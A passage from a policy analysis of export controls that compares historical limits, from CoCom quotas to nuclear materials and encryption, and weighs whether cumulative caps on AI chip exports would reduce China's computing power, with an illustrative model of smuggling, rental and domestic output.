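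The 10 per cent figure, by contrast, may understate the fall in imports, because it measures spending rather than quantity. Atradius, a credit insurer, cites KSE research showing that between 2021 and 2023 Russia's import prices rose 2.2-fold for products from the American chipmaker Analog Devices and 2.6-fold for those from Texas Instruments. If prices across all battlefield goods had risen by only half, a 10 per cent fall in spending would mean a 40 per cent fall in quantity.

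The size of the price increase depends on the comparison. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that in 2025 Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid for the same categories of goods. Across all suppliers, however, Russia paid less than 50 per cent above world prices for most of the war. Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021, perhaps because it bought better models, and the results also depend on how analysts treat extreme prices. The controls probably raised the prices Russia paid, but not fourfold overall.

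The effect on each product depended on who else could make it. China sells computer-controlled machine tools, and Russia imported more of them than before the war, at a high price. Sellers in Hong Kong replaced Western sellers of processors, but Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that most of these processors were still Western ones arriving by a longer route.

Neighbouring countries supplied Russia with less than their sudden growth in trade suggested. In *The Eurasian Roundabout*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov studied exports through Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. They found that EU exports of sanctioned goods to these countries rose by 30 per cent relative to other goods, but this replaced only a small fraction of what Russia had lost. They also found that some goods sent to these countries through Russia never arrived. In *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, Ito (2026) found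 that China, India and Turkey had expanded their sales of comparable goods.

Since March 2024 the European Union has required exporters of its most sensitive goods to forbid resale to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most other countries. The effect of these clauses is still unclear, because Egorov and colleagues' data end before the rule began and later trade totals also reflect other measures. An exporter can sue a buyer who breaks the clause, but first has to find out that the goods were resold to Russia.

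### What American officials checked

The United States tries to detect such resale with post-shipment checks. GAO's *Post-Shipment Verification Provides Limited Assurance* (2004) examined 7,680 licences for exports to China, India, Russia and other countries of concern in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. Officials had attached conditions to 99 per cent of the licences and completed checks on 428, about 6 per cent. The rate for all recent exports to China and Hong Kong is far lower, at one in 10,000, because few exports need a licence.

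The officials rated 82 per cent of the checks favourable, although in 62 of those cases nobody had seen the item. About a quarter of all checks took place at the importer's office, even though another company might be using the goods. GAO then contacted 25 of the foreign companies itself. Only five had a copy of the licence conditions, and nine said American officials had never raised them. One Indian company produced its sales contract instead when GAO asked for the conditions.

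Most of the officials also lacked training in the technologies they were checking. In one exception, American engineers spent a day learning about a set of chipmaking tools before inspecting them in China in February 2003, and they were able to establish that the factory was complying. A visit can evidently verify some technical conditions if the visitor knows what to look for.

Even unfavourable check results had little effect. Commerce officials told GAO that no closed enforcement case had begun with a post-shipment check. More than 20 years later, the Commerce Department's inspector general found that BIS had left 76 checks in China and Hong Kong open past its own deadlines, half of them for over a year. In 13 of these cases, BIS had not put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on its watch list, which triggers closer review of future licences. The inspector general's audit of the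 Russia controls found that BIS had added one company to the list 706 days late. It also concluded that BIS had no real way to measure whether its checks improved compliance.

### Chip factories that needed no licence

In 2007 BIS tried to replace some of this case-by-case work in China by approving whole companies as "validated end users". It later adapted this system for AI data centres. An approved company could import chipmaking tools without individual licences. In return, it promised to use them only for civilian production, keep records and accept visits by American officials.

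GAO's *Challenges with Commerce's Validated End-User Program* (2008) found that the programme had begun before the United States and China had agreed on terms for on-site reviews of approved companies. China barred its companies from hosting foreign export-control officials without permission. GAO recommended suspending the programme, but Commerce refused, arguing that it could use an existing agreement on inspections. By June 2008 only one of the three approved chipmakers had received any tools through the programme, which covered about 6 per cent of American chipmaking tool exports to China.

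Ordinary licences offered more protection on paper. Between fiscal years 2002 and 2007, 903 of the 1,466 licences for chipmaking equipment and materials required a post-shipment check. Commerce did not let GAO publish how many checks took place. Chinese factories could in any case buy tools from Europe and Japan. The best Chinese factories were only about one generation behind American ones.

In October 2022 the United States barred sales of tools for making advanced chips in China, which for processors meant the 14-nanometre generation or below. A year later, a congressional commission found that importers could often still buy the equipment by claiming it was for an older production line, and that capacity for inspections was limited (Taipei Times, 2023). The restriction had much the same weakness as the civilian-use condition at the Kama River truck plant, since one machine could serve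 both permitted and forbidden production.

BIS ended the approved status of foreign-owned chip factories in China in August 2025. In *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), it complained that the exemption was unfair to American competitors but did not allege any diversion. It planned to grant licences for the factories to keep running, but not to expand or upgrade. Samsung and SK Hynix then received annual licences for 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*, and needing American approval every year gives both companies a continuing reason to cooperate.

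### The past cases compared

The table covers the main limits from the Cold War to the Iran agreement. "Held" means that no known breach defeated the stated aim.

| Limit | Type | Stated aim | Foreign availability | Could buyers copy it? | Could officials count it? | Inspection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom quotas, 1950–58 | Quantity ceiling | Weaken the bloc's war economy | Some | Some goods | Yes, at export | None in the bloc | Higher costs; effect on volume unclear |
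| Computers at Serpukhov, 1971 | End-use condition | Peaceful work only | Low | Slowly | Yes | Visits possible | Unclear |
| Kama River plant, 1970s | End-use condition | Civilian truck production | High | Slowly | Machines, but not trucks | Visits possible | Army used the trucks |
| CIRUS reactor in India, 1956 | End-use condition | Peaceful use | Low | Slowly | Fuel and water | India inspected itself | Failed |
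| Norwegian heavy water in Israel, 1959 | End-use condition | Peaceful use | Low | With difficulty | Yes | None after 1961 | Failed, by most accounts |
| Research reactor fuel, 1955 | Quantity and performance ceilings | Fuel unsuitable for weapons | Low | With difficulty | Yes | US control over spent fuel | Held |
| Heavy water threshold, 1974 | Quantity threshold | Inspect all but trivial sales | Several suppliers | With difficulty | Yes | None below a ton a year | India secretly imported over 100 tons |
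| Iran's uranium stock, 2015 | Quantity ceiling, by agreement | About a year's warning of a bomb | Iran made its own | Already had | Yes | Frequent, with seals and cameras | Held until 2019 |
| 40-bit encryption, 1992 | Performance ceiling | Delay strong encryption abroad | High by 1999 | Freely | No | Product review before export | Delayed ordinary users |
| Cray computer in Delhi, 1989 | Performance ceiling and end-use condition | No military use | Low | Slowly | One machine | Continuous | Held, as far as anyone knows |
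| Computers by speed and user, 1996 | Performance ceiling and end-use condition | Keep fast machines from military users | Low, except for clusters | By clustering | Yes | About a quarter checked in 1998 | Some delay |

Inspection was the main difference between limits that held and limits that failed. Inspectors stayed at or often returned to the sites of the Delhi computer and Iran's uranium, while the failed nuclear conditions relied on the buyer's word or on a right that the supplier did not use. Being able to measure an item was not enough. Heavy water is easy to weigh, but suppliers did not combine their figures or confirm deliveries.

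Limits on amount were also harder to dispute than limits on purpose. An inspector can measure a stock of uranium, whereas India and the United States never agreed on what "peaceful" meant. The 1955 fuel limits also did not depend on the buyer keeping its promise.

Encryption fits this pattern badly, because the controls delayed its use in ordinary browsers even though nobody could count the copies. They worked through a few large American companies that wanted to obey the law. Such sellers are much easier to restrain than a buyer who is looking for a way around the controls. Western companies' direct sales to Russia fell sharply for a similar reason.

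Limits with modest aims fared best. Several limits delayed a buyer or raised its costs, but few stopped a determined government from getting what it wanted. This is partly because delay is an easier goal to meet, since almost any obstacle causes some. A delay is useful only if it is long enough to matter.

### Weak demand and other explanations

Some limits may have held because nobody tried to break them. Most countries that received American research reactors never tried to build a bomb, so their compliance is little evidence that the 6-kilogram ceiling worked. Low demand may also explain part of the apparent effect of CoCom's quotas and the encryption controls. It cannot explain the Russian results, because Russia's need for military components grew while its imports fell.

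Other policies are harder to rule out as explanations. Iran kept to its uranium limit in return for sanctions relief, and abandoned it after the United States restored sanctions. Miller's work suggests that the fear of sanctions also restrained other countries with nuclear industries. In Russia's case, some Western companies also stopped selling goods they could still legally sell. Egorov and colleagues allowed for this by comparing banned and permitted goods from the same country, and still found that the bans had a large effect.

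The buyer's own weaknesses, such as Soviet waste or India's unreliable heavy water plants, can make a limit look stronger than it was, but they can also be the reason it works. Heavy water suppliers had leverage over India only until its own plants improved. Export limits on things a buyer is learning to make therefore tend to work only for a time.

Eleven cases are too few to measure how much each feature contributed, especially because the features tend to occur together. Nuclear material, for example, was usually both countable and scarce. Historians also know more about the failures, because prosecutors, auditors and reporters investigated them.

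Undetected diversion has the opposite effect, making limits look more successful than they were. In 1986, for example, anyone relying on Norway's official statements would have counted its heavy water sale to Israel as a success.

Whether a limit succeeded also depends on the aim it is judged by, and governments changed their aims. The encryption limits, for example, worked for a while as a delay but failed to promote key recovery. BIS created the approved-user programme for Chinese factories to make trade easier, and 18 years later closed the exemption for foreign-owned plants as a loophole.

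## Whether the record applies to cumulative caps on computing hardware

Critics of limits on AI chips often cite the record of earlier export controls. They argue that buyers evaded those controls or turned to other suppliers, that AI chips resemble the goods those controls covered, and that caps on AI chips will therefore fail too.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) states a cautious version of the first premise, that export controls have had limited long-run success in halting the spread of technology. The earlier cases support this, but a cap that fails to halt the spread of computing power can still reduce how much of it a country has for several years. The paper accepts that controls make chips harder and more expensive to get in the short term. To conclude that caps fail, a critic also has to show that the delay is too short to justify them.

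### The cases critics rely on

James Lewis, a technology fellow at the think tank CEPA, sees earlier export controls as a long series of failures. The United States refused to sell drones to Turkey, so Turkey built its own, which now compete with American ones. After Washington blocked exports of satellites and their parts to China, the European Union subsidised its own component makers, and foreign manufacturers advertised satellites as free of American export rules. Buyers got around the computer limits of the 1990s by combining slower chips.

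The drone and satellite cases are good evidence that a refused buyer, or a rival seller, may enter the market. They are most relevant where a newcomer can make a good substitute within a few years. The computer case is evidence against performance ceilings but not against cumulative caps, which buyers cannot evade by combining slow chips. Lewis also says that American software makers were losing to foreign companies until the encryption controls ended. They did lose to Brokat in German banking, but American companies still made more than half of the world's information technology sales. Lewis accepts that controls can make a rival's programmes more expensive and less capable, but thinks the effect is too small to justify the damage to American industry.

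*Hard Then, Harder Now* draws a different lesson from the Cold War. It cites a US Defense Department calculation that Soviet acquisition of Western technology cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. The Soviet Union struggled to use much of the technology it acquired. China uses foreign technology far better, as its solar and battery industries show. The paper therefore predicts that present controls will do less than CoCom did.

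China's skill makes a lasting lead less likely, because its companies can develop substitutes. But it also means that China loses more from each chip it is denied, because its AI companies would put the chip to work at once. A Soviet ministry lost little when it was denied a computer it would have left idle.

### How far AI chips resemble earlier goods

No earlier good matches AI chips on every point that matters to a cap:

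| Property | AI chips | Closest precedent | Effect on a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Requires a chip factory | Reactor fuel | Helps |
| Number of makers | Very few at the leading edge | Heavy water in the 1950s | Helps |
| Foreign availability | Chinese chips, weaker and scarce | India's supercomputers | Weakens it over time |
| Ease of counting | Separate units with serial numbers | Intact fuel elements | Helps |
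| Resale value | High for their size | Heavy water sold through Hempel | Hurts |
| Mobility | Easy to ship | Electronics resold to Russia | Hurts |
| Pooling | Thousands can work together | Computer clusters around 2000 | Makes the total the right thing to limit |
| Remote access | Usable over a network | None close | Hurts |
| Ageing | Useful for a few years | Computers of the 1990s | Mixed |

Encryption is probably the least useful precedent for caps on chips, because anyone could copy a program for free. It is a better guide to what happens after a model has been trained, because the model is a file and a cap on chips cannot stop people from copying it.

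Heavy water is a much closer comparison. Few countries made it, brokers could resell it at a profit, and a buyer could build up a stock from small orders. AI chips come from an even narrower supply chain. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that only a handful of companies worldwide run the advanced chip factories, supply the machines that print the finest circuits, package the chips, or make their high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Unlike AI chips, though, heavy water lasts for decades and can't be used from another country.

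Like AI chips, the computers of the 1990s aged quickly and worked in clusters, but unlike AI chips, their processors came from many companies. A cluster also delivers less performance than the sum of its chips. A cap measured in TPP would count Nvidia's H800 and H100 equally, but the H800 has slower connections, and an expert quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now* estimated that a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more H800s to match 1,000 H100s.

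Resale is profitable enough to attract smugglers. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese buyers on the black market were paying about $330,000 for a server with eight H200s, 50 per cent more than Nvidia's price for China. That is a margin of about $110,000 per server, or nearly $14,000 per chip, before the smuggler's costs. China's import restrictions contributed to the price. A few of the chips fit in a shoebox, so they are also far easier to move than the mainframes at Serpukhov.

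*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that chip sales have a fairly short effect because chips are typically useful for only a few years, while a chip factory can keep producing for many. Each smuggled shipment therefore gives a country only a temporary gain, and a country that depends on smuggled chips has to keep smuggling to replace them.

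### No minimum amount

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium and recommends that governments track both. The comparison is useful for tracking but offers little help in deciding how large a cap should be. A country with 3 kilograms of plutonium cannot build a bomb whose design requires 6, but a country with half as many AI chips as another can still train the same model in roughly twice the time. It can also train a smaller model sooner, or run a finished one for about half as many users.

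Better training methods also reduce the number of chips needed to train a given model. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide system for stopping very large training runs. They concede that such improvements would soon make any fixed threshold out of date, and suggest that a panel of experts revise the threshold regularly. The physics of a bomb, by contrast, has not changed since 1955, though designers have learned to use less material.

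The effect of a chip cap is therefore better described as a delay, because there is no natural point below which a country is safe. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the computing power used to train leading models has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If a country's training runs would otherwise grow at that rate, a cap that divides its computing power by *f* delays it by ln *f* ÷ ln 4.2 years. Halving the country's computing power causes a delay of about six months, and cutting it to a tenth causes a delay of about 19 months.

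If a country's training runs would only have doubled in size each year, halving its computing power would delay it by a full year. The formula leaves out talent and better methods, which could shorten the delay, and it holds only if the cut affects training as much as other uses. A government could instead protect its most important training runs by taking chips from less important work.

### A model of a cap on third countries

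A simple model shows when a cap on many third countries would reduce the computing power of a restricted country. The numbers are illustrative assumptions rather than forecasts. They cover three years and count chips in H100-equivalents:

*computing power at the end = starting stock + licensed imports + diverted imports + domestic output − retirements + rented access*

Rented access means the chips abroad that the country's companies are renting when the period ends. The other terms describe chips inside the country.

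Suppose the restricted country starts with 1.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly what ChinaTalk estimates China had at home from all sources. It retires 900,000 of them, makes 3 million and receives no licensed imports. Third countries buy 12 million without a cap and 6 million with one, the latter being about the sum of the default caps in the diffusion rule. In both cases, smugglers divert 5 per cent of the third countries' chips, and the restricted country's companies rent 10 per cent of the rest.

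Without a cap, the country gets 600,000 diverted chips and rents 1.14 million. Both amounts are somewhat above ChinaTalk's estimates for China, which include 1.03 million rented. The country's total, in millions, is 1.8 + 0 + 0.6 + 3.0 − 0.9 + 1.14 = 5.64. The cap halves the diverted and rented chips, which lowers the total by 15 per cent to 4.77 million. By the earlier formula, this delays the country by about six weeks, or by three months if its training runs would only have doubled each year.

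Changing the assumptions gives very different results:

| Scenario | Domestic output | Diverted | Rented, of the rest | Total without cap | Total with cap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3.0 million | 5% | 10% | 5.6 million | 4.8 million | 15% |
| Weak domestic industry | 0.3 million | 5% | 10% | 2.9 million | 2.1 million | 30% |
| Strong domestic industry | 12 million | 5% | 10% | 14.6 million | 13.8 million | 6% |
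| More smuggling and rental | 3.0 million | 15% | 20% | 7.7 million | 5.8 million | 25% |
| Smugglers and renters get as many chips as before | 3.0 million | 0.6 million | 1.14 million | 5.6 million | 5.6 million | None |

The cap matters most when the restricted country makes few chips itself and depends heavily on chips sold to its neighbours, and is almost irrelevant when the country has a strong chip industry of its own.

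The last row shows the most serious problem for a cap. Smugglers and Chinese renters together want 1.74 million of the third countries' chips, and 6 million are still available. If they outbid everyone else, they get as many chips as before, and the cap takes chips only from hospitals, universities and companies with no connection to China. The cap would be certain to reduce the smugglers' and renters' combined share only if total sales to third countries fell below 1.74 million. The actual result would probably be between the first and last rows, because higher prices and tighter supply would discourage some buyers.

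Even in the starting case, the cap withholds 6 million chips from third countries to keep 870,000 from serving the restricted one, so about six in every seven withheld chips would have gone to other users. If officials could enforce it, a rule that cut the rented share from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would lower the total slightly more, to 4.6 million, without a cap.

Licensed sales can also cancel the benefit of a cap. BIS had approved the sale of about 880,000 chips to China by May 2026. In the model, a similar number of H200s reaching China would have restored everything the cap removed.

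### Chips that move after the count

Officials usually count chips when an exporter ships them, but the chips can move later. Suppose a country imports all 50,000 chips allowed under its cumulative cap, then loses 10,000 to smugglers. The official total is still 50,000, although only 40,000 remain in the country. The country cannot legally replace the missing chips, which gives its government some reason to guard them.

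A ceiling on how many chips a country may hold at one time would work worse than a cumulative cap, because each chip that left would make room for another. If 10,000 left each year and were replaced, the country would pass on 50,000 in five years without exceeding its limit. The 1955 limits on reactor fuel avoided this problem because spent fuel had to go to an approved plant. A similar limit on chips would require proof that the owner had destroyed each missing chip or sent it to an approved buyer.

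Moving a chip also has less effect if the restricted country was already renting it. In the model, smuggling another 300,000 chips out of third countries after the three years would add only about 270,000 to the total, because companies in the restricted country were already renting a tenth of them. The country's main gain would be firmer control over the chips.

Buyers can also stockpile before a count begins. In its study of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, Epoch AI reports that Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024. That was enough for one to two million of Huawei's chips. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes the same problem with chipmaking machines, which Chinese companies bought after Washington announced its controls but before its partners announced theirs. The diffusion rule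 reduced the advantage of a last-minute rush by starting its count of exports shortly before BIS issued the rule.

### How many chips China can make

Domestic output makes the largest difference in the model, and estimates of it have changed a good deal. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, four times the maximum that the head of BIS gave Congress that June, and expects 1.5 million in 2026. Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's H100, so the 2026 output would equal about 880,000 H100s in computing power. Nvidia's expected 2026 output equals 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power.

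Much of Huawei's output has depended on foreign parts. According to McGuire, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made nearly three million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI expects only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 to use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It expects another 750,000 to use slower memory and the rest to use foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. A cap on finished chips would not count the foreign dies or memory.

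Memory now limits China's production of AI chips more than the supply of dies does. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, could make tens of millions of Huawei dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. Most of those dies could not become useful AI chips without enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI expects Huawei to make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output, if it uses only Chinese HBM. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which Chinese memory production grows much faster, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million. A cap on third countries would by then have little effect on China's total.

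Chinese companies are meanwhile taking over the Chinese market. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that they will supply nearly 90 per cent of China's high-end AI chips this year. The share is high partly because both governments have restricted imports, so it does not show that Chinese companies have enough chips. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes a widening gap between demand and supply. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months but admitted that supply could not keep up.

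Supporters of full denial think these shortages show that the controls are working. McGuire calculated that getting three million H200s in 2026 would give China an amount of computing power that it could not make itself in a single year until at least 2028. He also argued that even if Huawei's production grew a hundredfold by 2027, it would still be less than half of Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress (IFP) adds that American sales would hardly slow Huawei's growth, because China is likely to guarantee demand for domestic chips anyway.

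The production figures support their view that China could not quickly replace large American sales. McGuire was less accurate about what China wanted. He thought its refusal of Nvidia's weaker H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips, but China then kept out most of the H200s too. Smuggling and rental also undermine denial, as they do any other limit. In the model's starting case, the restricted country receives no licensed chips but still gets 1.74 million through these routes.

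### Whether controls speed China up

*Hard Then, Harder Now* suggests that scarcity may be improving Chinese technology by forcing engineers to use weak chips efficiently. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, is the usual example. A Brookings analysis from the same month, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), made the same argument.

Scarcity could also improve Huawei's software. Epoch AI explains that Chinese AI companies forced to use Huawei's chips find faults that Huawei can then correct, and better software attracts more users. Nvidia's software improved in much the same way. But the process has not gone far. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint. DeepSeek's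 engineers may have become more inventive, but they would presumably have achieved more with the same methods and more chips.

Trends that began before the controls are weak evidence that the controls accelerated Chinese innovation. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) links Chinese patents to the scientific papers behind them. The share of that science produced in China rose from 1 per cent in 2000 to 26 per cent in 2025 and passed the American share in 2021, a year before the main chip controls. The finding suggests that limits on the export of scientific knowledge have become less effective. It is much weaker evidence about limits on physical chips, which China still cannot make in sufficient numbers.

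*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent applications before and after American technology restrictions. In the affected fields, American applications in China fell by 12 to 90 per cent relative to those from other foreign countries. Chinese applications in the United States fell by 9 to 40 per cent relative to Chinese applications elsewhere. Companies may have stopped applying for patents in a market they expected to lose, so the fall does not show that they invented less. But the paper suggests that losing American customers also weakened Chinese companies' incentive to innovate, which would slow their innovation rather than accelerate it.

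A rough comparison shows how large the acceleration would have to be. China provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. If it could buy a fifth of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, it would get the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, about five times Huawei's expected output. China would therefore end the year with more computing power under free trade, even if Huawei made nothing without the controls. This assumes that the Chinese government would allow those imports, which is doubtful given its treatment of the H200.

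The controls may still have made the Chinese government more determined to restrict imports. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate, reports a widespread concern that buying H200s would make China dependent on a supply the US government could cut off again. If the controls had this effect, the earlier bans helped Huawei in a way that later sales could not undo. Controls can therefore reduce China's computing power now and strengthen its chip industry in the long run.

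### Caps with inspectors behind them

Some researchers think counting chips could work if it began at the factory and continued after delivery. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a system in which inspectors would follow each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to an approved data centre. Governments would normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the system, and production would stop at any factory the inspectors could not monitor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests starting with the makers of HBM and processor dies, because so few companies make these parts.

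These proposals resemble the 2015 agreement with Iran more than an export licence. They would cover domestic production, which an American export cap leaves out, but only if the producing countries let inspectors in. China resisted American visits to a few hundred imported computers in the 1990s, so it would probably want a great deal in return for opening its chip factories. The Iranian case also shows the risk of a party leaving, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that a country could join, build up its chip industry and then withdraw.

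Hendrycks and colleagues have a more limited aim for their tracking system, which is to keep AI chips from terrorists and small hostile states. Such buyers cannot make advanced chips, so they have to smuggle, rent or steal them. That removes the largest term in the model, but these buyers also need far fewer chips. A leak of 5,000 chips would be less than 0.1 per cent of the 6 million that third countries could buy under the cap, and too small to matter to China, but it could give a small state more computing power than it could get in any other way. Stopping a leak of that size would depend on tracing individual chips, because even a much lower national cap would leave enough to steal.
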